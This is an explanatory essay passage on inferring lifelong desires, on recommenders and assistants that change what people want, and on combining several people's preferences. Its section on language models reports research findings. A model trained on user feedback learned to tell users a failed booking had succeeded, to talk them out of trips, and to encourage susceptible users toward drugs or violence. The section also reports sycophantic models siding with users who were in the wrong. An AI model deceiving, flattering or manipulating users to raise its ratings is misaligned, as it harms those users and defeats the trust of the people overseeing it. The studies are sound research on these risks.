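If she wants to perform, practising and then giving the concert is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she wants to practise, the same plan is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Under both accounts, practising and then cancelling is worth 0, and dinner is worth 6. The accounts therefore predict the same behaviour, including how often she slips.

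This is an example of what researchers call potential-based shaping. One can add any number *h*(*s*) for each situation *s* to the reward function, as long as the person receives the number on arriving in the situation and pays it back on leaving:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

In this formula, *a* is the act, *s*′ is the situation it leads to, *β* is the discount (0.9 for Ana), and E is the average over what might happen. In the table, being prepared for the concert has an *h* of 10 and every other situation has an *h* of 0.

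So a learner may be unable to tell whether Ana wants something for its own sake or as a means. The difference can matter when circumstances change. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that the hall will close before the concert. If Ana wants to perform, practising is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so she should have dinner. If she wants to practise for its own sake, practising is still worth 9. A system with the wrong account of her desires would give her bad advice, even though it had predicted her choices perfectly until then.

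Recent work makes this limit more precise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that data, however rich, can identify rewards for acts only up to this kind of shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results from finite lists of situations and acts to much more general settings. In those settings, behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for acts that the person has no chance of doing.

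Researchers have proposed several ways to choose among the remaining reward functions. One is to observe the same person in two environments, which can identify her rewards up to a constant if acts have sufficiently different consequences in each. Ana's leaking roof is a simple case, since her choice now depends on what she wants. But nobody can observe whether she would still want to play if she had grown up in a family of accountants.

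A researcher can also assume that she knows the reward for one act in every situation, and work out the others from that. For example, in a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of 0. This is plausible for someone who puts down a story, but it would be a poor assumption about Ana, who might feel guilty or relieved if she stopped playing. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do under new conditions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise uses a normalising assumption to select one reward function from those that fit the observed behaviour.

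*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers preferring reward functions with few non-zero entries or a simple structure. In the table above, preferring fewer non-zero entries would favour the account in which Ana wants to perform. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong about a pianist who loves practising and finds concerts a chore.

Beliefs cause a similar problem, since Ana might stay because she loves music or because she wrongly thinks she can't get a visa. Researchers often assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Sometimes they can instead assume what people want and infer their beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, and estimated how they thought the direction of their serve affected their chances. A safe assumption about what someone wants from her life is much harder to find.

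### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to help a system learn what people want from repeated choices. It relies on a model from psychology in which a person gradually accumulates evidence for each option. Her running total drifts towards the option she prefers, at a speed equal to the utility gap, but it also jitters at random. She chooses when the total reaches a threshold *a* on either side. If the jitter has a standard size of 1, then:

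P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*a* × gap))

mean time = (*a* / gap) × tanh(*a* × gap)

The probability is the same as in the usual choice rule, with *b* equal to 2*a*. People are more consistent, on this model, because they wait for more evidence. The model can therefore separate the two versions of Ana who both practise on 88% of evenings:

| | Utility gap | *b* | Practises | Mean time to decide |
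|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire, hasty choices | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Weaker desire, careful choices | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the careful Ana takes four times as long.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports, from both theory and experiments, that response times are especially useful when preferences are strong. With *b* at 1, someone with a gap of 4 picks her preferred option 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a gap of 5, a difference that would take several hundred choices to notice. But in this model, the person with the larger gap takes about 18% less time to decide.

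In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved a more general result that doesn't depend on a particular formula for the noise. They count someone as preferring A to B if A's average utility for that person is higher. Choosing A more often isn't enough to show this. Suppose A is better for Ana by 1 on 70% of occasions, but B is better by 5 on the other 30%. She chooses A most of the time, but B is better on average by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8.

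If larger gaps produce faster choices, Ana's choices of B will be the quick ones. Roughly, the theorem is that A must be at least as good as B on average if, at every moment after the question, she is at least as likely to have chosen A by then as B. Ana's choices fail this test because the earliest are all of B. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if we also assume noise is symmetric, response times can predict preferences between options the person has never compared. For example, if Ana picks both the piano and the move over an office job, but picks the piano faster, she probably prefers the piano to the move.

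These inferences depend on how well response time tracks strength of preference. In the psychological model, doubling Ana's utility gap, threshold and jitter together would leave both her choices and her response times unchanged, so inferring the size of the gap requires assuming a standard jitter. Response times also include reading, which takes up most of the time when a person compares two long answers from a chatbot. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training method in which small errors in estimating the response-time model don't bias what the system learns about rewards, but that doesn't help if response times reflect something other than preference.

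Habit may be the main difficulty in judging lifelong desires by how quickly people state them. Ana has been telling people since she was six that she wants to be a pianist, so she could probably say it instantly even if she had begun to doubt it. She might take longer to say that she wants to move, just because nobody has asked her before.

### What people click on and what they would ideally want

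Choices made in a moment can also differ from what people want on reflection. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the effects of basing recommendations on one or the other. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both ratings. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 posts. Each then received a recommendation from ten other articles, based on their predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance.

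The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal groups for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Apart from the first and last rows, the scores are on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
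| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

So people got more enjoyment from the articles they were drawn to, but thought the others had done them more good. This differs from the split between wanting and liking in addiction research, because people here liked the kind of article they chose.

The experiment was large, and ten of the eleven predictions the researchers had registered in advance were correct. But it measured the effect of one article in one sitting, and everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it. The researchers had also selected the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed. Someone who has just read about personal finance may say she is better off because that is what a sensible person would say. It would be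 more convincing to check a month later whether she had saved any money.

The two kinds of recommendation also differed more in how ideal they were than in how tempting they were. In a simulation with the earlier participants, the articles chosen for actual preferences scored 57 out of 100 for how much people actually wanted to read them, while those chosen for ideal preferences scored 52. On ideal preferences, they scored 50 and 65 respectively. The study may therefore make targeting ideal preferences look better than it would on a platform with millions of very tempting posts.

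Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that its ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting which ones users would engage with, for example by replying to them or lingering on them. For each tweet, the researchers asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

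Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. A system that learned only from engagement would therefore have wrongly predicted which political tweets users said they wanted.

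Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, which suggests that people's considered preferences can be partisan too.

The re-ranking used a very small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, so it provides little evidence of what a platform could achieve with all its content. The participants were American online workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study also covered each user's timeline at only one point in time.

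Both experiments show that a system can reach different conclusions about what people want depending on which attitude it measures. Neither is about lifelong desires, though, and a considered opinion about a news article may be only a few seconds old. In Ana's case, a system that counted her messages to her partner might well infer that she wants to move. If it instead used her opinion of which life was better, it would infer that she wants to stay.

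### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

When we speak of correcting people's mistakes, we seem to assume that they have consistent underlying preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), where they discuss a common approach in behavioural economics that treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to recover the preferences a person would have without those errors. They say that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

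Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is. She might know everything about both and simply feel more like eating whichever she sees first. In that case she has made no mistake in reasoning, so asking what she would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control doesn't produce a single preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists have given no psychological explanation of why people would have consistent preferences without errors.

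Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right about many particular mistakes. If Ana thinks the visa deadline is in June when it is in May, a friend can correct her without assuming she has a complete ranking of possible lives. Similarly, the addict may be able to say that she wants to stop, and a learner could respect this without assuming all her other preferences are consistent.

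But the reply doesn't help a learner that fits a single utility function to everything a person does and treats whatever doesn't fit as noise. Such a learner will assign a number to each of Ana's two lives whether or not she has ranked them. If she hasn't, the numbers may depend mostly on which week of her behavior it was fitted to. If people construct their preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, it would be better for the learner to report that Ana hasn't decided and describe the considerations she is still weighing.

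### What a learner would have to record

A typical comparison in a reward model's training data shows two options and which one someone picked. If Ana picked the pianist's life, the record wouldn't show whether she had wanted it since she was six or since that morning. To represent her desire as lifelong, a learner would need to store more about it:

| | The piano | The move |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Twenty-four years, with little opposition until the past year | One year |
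| Links to other aims | Her teaching, her friendships in the orchestra, where she lives | Her partner, living further from her parents |
| Endorsement | Glad that she wants it, with some doubts about how it began | Glad that she loves her partner, unsure about leaving |

To estimate how long Ana has had a desire, a learner needs evidence from different times. It could ask her the same question every few months, or look at old diaries and letters if she let it. Her memory is a weaker source, because people who now want something may exaggerate how long they have wanted it. Persistence is more than duration, so the learner should also record any setbacks the desire has lasted through, such as an injury or failed auditions.

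Links are harder to observe, because behaviour often doesn't show whether people want something for its own sake or as a means. The learner could ask hypothetical questions, such as whether Ana would still want to teach if she could never perform again. If most of her other aims would lose their point without the piano, her desire to play organises her life in a way that a merely frequent wish does not.

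To record endorsement, the learner would need to ask Ana whether she wants to keep the desire, and ask again after she has thought about where it came from. It would have to assume that her answers are usually sincere, which is one of the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. It should also store her answers separately from the strength of the desire. If it combined them, an intense craving she wished she didn't have could get the same score as a mild wish she was happy to have.

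The learner would still need to know how much each of these should count. Someone who accepts Bostrom's principle would multiply strength by duration, while someone persuaded by Parfit's example of the poet would give past years no weight of their own. The learner can't work out from Ana's history which of them is right, so it should probably show her the record and let her decide how to use it.

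## AI systems that change the desires they learn from

An assistant that kept a record of Ana's desires would probably also affect them. If it asked her every week whether she still missed playing, she might start to miss it more. Most methods for inferring desires treat them as already there to be measured. But a system that is rewarded for satisfying desires can succeed either by giving people what they want or by leading them to want things that are easier to provide.

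### A two-evening example

Suppose a video service recommends something to Ana each evening and she rates it. She currently gives recordings of recitals a 6 and celebrity gossip clips a 2. If she spends one evening on the clips, she will acquire a taste for them. From then on she will give clips an 11 and recitals only a 3. Over two evenings, the service has four possible plans:

| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total |
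|---|---|---|---|
| Recitals both evenings | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Clips both evenings | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| A recital, then clips | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Clips, then a recital | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A system that maximises her total rating will show her clips on both evenings. Nobody has to program it to change her taste, because the change raises its score. If it planned only one evening ahead, it would show her a recital. Over *n* evenings, recitals get a total rating of 6*n* and clips get 2 + 11(*n* − 1), so after ten evenings the totals are 60 and 101.

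This isn't obviously bad for Ana, who enjoys the clips by the second evening. Whether it is bad for her depends on whether we judge by her present taste or her later taste, so we need to decide which should count.

### Reward functions that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Their model adds a person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything about her that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and an act can change θ as well as the outside world.

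Each reward function can score any act, including acts that take place while the person is in a different state. This means that Ana's present taste can give a low score to an evening of clips that she will enjoy at the time. The system's total score is then

*U* = Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the system's act and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The model leaves open which θ to use at each step. If some policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case "normatively ambiguous". Ana's case is ambiguous because recitals are best by her present taste and clips are best by the taste she could acquire.

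They define a system as having an incentive to influence someone if every policy that maximises its score would make her evaluations develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They also prove a result for cases where a person has two possible states and the system can move her permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average score is higher after the move than without it, a system that scores each moment by her desires at that moment will have an incentive to influence her once it plans far enough ahead. In Ana's case, the best average is 11 after the move and 6 without it, and planning over two evenings is enough to create the incentive.

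Making systems plan only for the short term would not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it brings immediate gains. Clickbait, for instance, gets more clicks today but makes people trust the service less tomorrow. A system that planned further ahead would account for the lost trust and avoid clickbait.

### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system when desires change. Four of them give these totals for Ana, assuming that her taste would have stayed the same without the service:

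| Desires used for scoring | Recitals | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 12 | 4 |
| Those she has at the end | 12 | 22 |
| Those she has at each moment | 12 | 13 |
| Those she would have had without influence | 12 | 4 |

Scoring by her initial or uninfluenced desires seems to give the right answer here, but each of the four fails in some other case.

Judging a system by a person's final desires has some appeal because people often understand what they want better in hindsight, but the system can change those desires. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He currently values exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Judged by his final desires, exposing him scores 100 after one step,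 while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this standard, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

Scoring each moment by the desires Bob has at that moment protects him only when few steps are counted. Over two steps, exposing him scores −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him becomes the better option, with a score of 100 against 30. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come close to using this standard, because people click according to what they want when they click.

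A system that scores by people's initial desires can trap them in those desires or make them miserable. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, and he later started to have doubts, the system would try to draw him back in. Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him, and then he finds that he hates being a poet. If the assistant scores by his initial desires, it will keep encouraging him anyway.

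"Initial" here refers to the time when the system started learning, which may be long after a desire began. If Ana's assistant started learning about her last month, the starting point would include her year-old wish to move along with her wish to be a pianist. So this standard doesn't favour lifelong desires as such.

The standard of uninfluenced desires allows for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, so it is less likely to trap people. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone. It also rules out some improvements. Diana is tired, on the sofa with her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it did, she would feel energetic, be glad of the nudge, and then want it to nudge her even when she was tired. But the trainer should leave her on the sofa if it goes by the desires she would have had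 without it.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but any rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. One could object that the numbers omit something, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete, but think that eliciting everything that matters would be very hard in practice. They seem right about this, but it makes their result more a warning about incomplete descriptions of people than a proof that the two cases are alike.

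They also propose a more cautious standard, under which a system may do something only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is rated higher in some states without being rated lower in others. This protects Bob, but Diana's trainer again has to do nothing.

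Each of the eight standards either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose desires are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### Evidence from language models

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses imaginary people and numbers that the researchers chose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback actually produces manipulation. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model from Meta to get more approval from simulated users, whose feedback came from other language models. The users asked for therapy-style support, help with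 bookings, advice about risky choices, or answers to political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, for example, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with the others.

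The booking conversations are closest to the problem of making desires easier to satisfy. The model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and at first the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, since users who no longer want to travel won't complain about a failed booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

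Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, didn't help much. Tests for flattery and toxic language often found no difference between the manipulative models and the original one. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reveal what produces an answer, but this result suggests we can't rely on a system's own explanation of why a change would benefit someone.

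These results show that training can find manipulative strategies when they are rewarded, but not how often such strategies would work on real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. In the conversations about risky choices, they assumed that users who did the harmful thing would have a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic.

Studies of flattering assistants provide evidence about real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a question from someone who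 had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering assistant, over eight rounds of conversation. In a separate experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict along with one of two AI replies. On seven-point scales, the flattering version had these effects compared with the other one:

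| Outcome | Own conflict | Hypothetical conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 | +2.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.45 |

Participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. So training a model on such ratings would probably make it more flattering. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the study, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, in *Science* in March 2026.

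A person who no longer wants to apologise to her sister now wants something slightly different. But these experiments measured intentions right after a conversation or a short text, so the effect might fade by the next morning. They also compared two kinds of AI advice with each other, so part of the difference may come from the less flattering advice persuading people that they were wrong.

AI systems can also shift people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views on policy issues. It also cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome this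 second change, which is roughly Bob's case in reverse.

Changing an opinion can change a desire that depends on it, but none of these studies measured the aims people organise their lives around. It would take years to find out whether an assistant could weaken a desire like Ana's desire to play. The best evidence so far shows that training can reward AI systems for influencing people, and that brief conversations can affect what people believe and intend.

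### Proposals to govern preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to satisfy desires as they stand at one moment. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A system should try to improve a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

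- *Inner coherence.* It doesn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The person wouldn't reject what happened when she looks back on it.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

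The constraint on influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose Ana's preference for moving is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there without her assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 over three months. The differences from 0.5 add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30. If the limit is 0.25, the assistant has violated the constraint.

Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to control how fast her preference changes. But as written, it restricts how far her preference can be from the baseline at any one time. With a limit of 0.2, the assistant could move her from 0.5 to 0.65 overnight. To limit speed, they would need to restrict the change from one month to the next as well.

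The constraints work better together than separately. Bob the conspiracy theorist might well endorse his own conversion, but the system would have made his beliefs less accurate. Ana's gossip clips are harder to rule out, because she may have no false beliefs about them and may be glad she discovered them. The clips might conflict with her musical ambitions, but the service could reduce that conflict by weakening the ambitions. A strict limit on influence would prevent this, but it might also prevent a teacher's app from getting her to love Bartók. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a different baseline in education, such as the influence of a human tutor.

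Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind mathematically model how a population's values change when everyone has a personal AI assistant. In the model, people learn from their circumstances, copy their neighbours and sometimes explore at random. Each assistant gradually updates its own model of its user's values and pulls the user towards the values in that model. If the assistant updates slowly, it pulls people back towards values they used to hold.

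The effect is easy to calculate if we leave out neighbours and random exploration. When the values that suit people's circumstances move at a steady speed *v*, it follows from the model's equations that people's own values eventually trail behind by

lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how quickly it updates. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, people without an assistant have a lag of 0.1. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 raises the lag to 0.14 if it updates quickly (*λ* = 0.5) and to 0.5 if it updates slowly (*λ* = 0.05).

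People may not notice that they have fallen behind. In the model, they use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, so a user and her assistant can suit each other well even as both lose touch with everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning assistants to a fixed picture of someone's values is risky and that assistants should adapt. But the assistants in their model only pull people towards their own past values. The model therefore captures the kind of trap that initial desires create, but it doesn't cover a service that gives Ana a new taste.

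### Which changes are good?

One objection to these proposals is that nobody can govern how desires develop without deciding which developments are good. Tomašev and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that each environment has a best set of values. They say they aren't making an ethical claim and that people may sometimes have a duty to resist their society. But the assumption matters to anyone who wants to use the model as a guide. Ruth, whose parents raised her to serve a husband, lives in circumstances that reward deference, so the model would count her adaptive preference as a success.

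Kanwal and Tran accept the objection. They write that alignment remains "underdetermined" until people decide which changes count as improvements, and that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They answer that every system that shapes preferences already relies on such judgements, and that it is better to state them openly. They point out that schools try to teach fairness and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks designers could stay neutral, but it gives less reason to trust designers with the decision, since a company may profit from the changes it is supposed to limit.

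Another reply is to judge systems by whether they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Ruan (2026) proposes this standard in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warning that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. By this standard, the gossip clips are bad for Ana if they leave her less able to concentrate on a long piece. Like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the standard works best for clear harms. It wouldn't tell an assistant whether to strengthen Ana's desire to play or her desire to move, because she could flourish in either life.

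A third possibility is to let people decide which changes they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate changes in their own desires as well as acts and outcomes. Diana might agree in advance that her trainer may nudge her when she is tired, while Bob would presumably refuse to let anyone turn him into a conspiracy theorist. This would distinguish the two cases, which otherwise have the same numbers. But someone has to decide when to ask, because Diana would probably refuse if asked while she was on the sofa. Ruth might also refuse any change that would make her less obedient. Asking in advance gives extra authority to whichever desires a person has at the time, much as scoring by initial desires does.

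People may also care how their desires are changed. Suppose one assistant tells Ana accurately what it costs to live abroad, and she becomes less keen to move. Another plays her favourite Schubert sonata whenever she opens the visa form, and she becomes less keen by the same amount. Neither has told her anything false, and a limit on the size of the change would apply equally to both. Ana would probably mind only the second, because the first gave her information she could weigh for herself. A designer could forbid the second kind of influence without knowing whether moving would be better for her, but would still have to distinguish informing someone from influencing her through her feelings.

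## Combining the desires of different people

Ana's decision also affects other people. Suppose her mother and father each want her to stay, by 1 unit, while her partner wants her to move, by 5. Ana still can't make up her mind, so she offers to do whatever the three of them want overall. What they want overall depends on how she combines their desires:

| Method | Stay | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
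| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | Stay |
| Adding strengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 | Move |
| Adding strengths after rescaling each person's range to 0–1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | Stay |

Rescaling gives each person's least preferred option a 0 and their favourite a 1. With only two options, it always agrees with a majority vote.

It may seem fairer than adding the original numbers, because nobody gets more influence just by wanting things intensely. But it can make the result depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose Ana also considers playing in the bar of a cruise ship, which her parents would hate. On the original scale, each parent gives staying a 10, moving a 9 and the ship a 0, while her partner gives them 0, 5 and 2. After rescaling, the scores are:

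| Option | Mother | Father | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Cruise ship | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Moving now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about staying or moving.

Ana can choose her career without giving her family a vote. But a company that trains one chatbot for millions of people has to make some decisions for all of them at once, so it needs a way to combine what they want.

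### Finding a common unit

Adding strengths makes sense only if a unit represents the same strength of desire for everyone. Utilities based on gambles don't guarantee this, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. If we divide all the partner's numbers by 5, they represent the same preferences, but the sum now favours staying by 2 to 1. We couldn't tell from the partner's choices between gambles which set of numbers to use.

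To add the strengths of different people's desires, we need to compare one person's gain with another's loss, such as whether the partner would gain more from the move than the parents would lose. We don't need to know who is better off to begin with, though we would need to know this for a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person.

People compare differences all the time. Most would agree that someone with a broken leg needs the last seat on the bus more than a healthy teenager does. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Ng defends such comparisons, which many economists reject. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest change a person can notice. These increments could serve as a common unit for comparing, for example, a gain of twenty increments for the partner from moving with a gain of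 three for each parent from staying.

People have proposed measuring happiness this way, but the method has two drawbacks here. Someone who notices finer differences in how she feels would get more weight, which isn't obviously fair. The partner might also want Ana to move for reasons that have little to do with happiness, and then the steps wouldn't measure how strong that desire is.

### Harsanyi's theorem

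Even with a common unit, we would need a reason to add up different people's wellbeing. Utilitarians believe that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the effects on each person but never explained why they should do this instead of giving extra weight to people who are badly off.

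Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to supply the missing argument. He considered an observer who ranks lotteries on behalf of a fixed group of people, and assumed three things:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
- The observer's ranking does too.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, the observer ranks it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, she ranks it higher.

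It follows that the observer's ranking matches a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where every weight is positive.

An example shows why the conditions lead to adding. Ana's mother and father sing in different choirs, which perform on the same night, and each wants Ana to accompany theirs. If she plays for her mother's choir, her mother gets a utility of 1 and her father gets 0. If she plays for her father's choir, they get 0 and 1. If she plays half of each concert, they both get 0.5. Each parent is then indifferent between the split evening and a coin toss that decides which choir she plays for all evening, so the third condition requires the observer to be indifferent too. Since the observer also follows expected utility theory, her value for the split evening must be exactly halfway between her values for the other two, with nothing added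 because it treats the parents equally.

Someone who cares about equality may reject the third condition because the coin toss is certain to leave one parent with nothing, and the split evening isn't. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the second condition instead. If the observer is indifferent between the two choirs, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking the mother's. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

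The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. In Ana's case, the sum favours moving by 5 to 2 if everyone has a weight of 1, but favours staying by 2 to 1 if the partner's weight is 0.2. An observer using either set of weights satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions. One could add a condition that the observer treats everyone alike, but that requires the common unit that was missing in the first place.

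### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, calling the result "primarily a representation theorem". Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi's numbers describe how people choose between lotteries.

His objection is easier to see with numbers. Suppose we could measure welfare independently, and that both of Ana's parents are cautious, so that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. Either of them would then accept a welfare of 0.25 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 1. With equal weights, two possible outcomes compare as follows:

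| | Mother's welfare | Father's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Outcome Q | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |

P has more welfare and Q has more utility, so a traditional utilitarian would choose P and Harsanyi's observer would choose Q.

John Weymark argued in 1991 that the shape of the observer's formula has no ethical significance, because the formula would no longer be a simple sum if we represented the same preferences by the squares of these utilities.

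Harsanyi replied that Sen would let policymakers maximise a sum of utilities while forbidding them to call it welfare, which he described as a "camouflage operation". That doesn't answer Sen, but Greaves thinks Harsanyi had good reason to be puzzled. She argues that before decision theory, words like "welfare" were probably too vague to pick out one exact scale. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi offered a way to make a vague word precise, rather than confusing utility with welfare.

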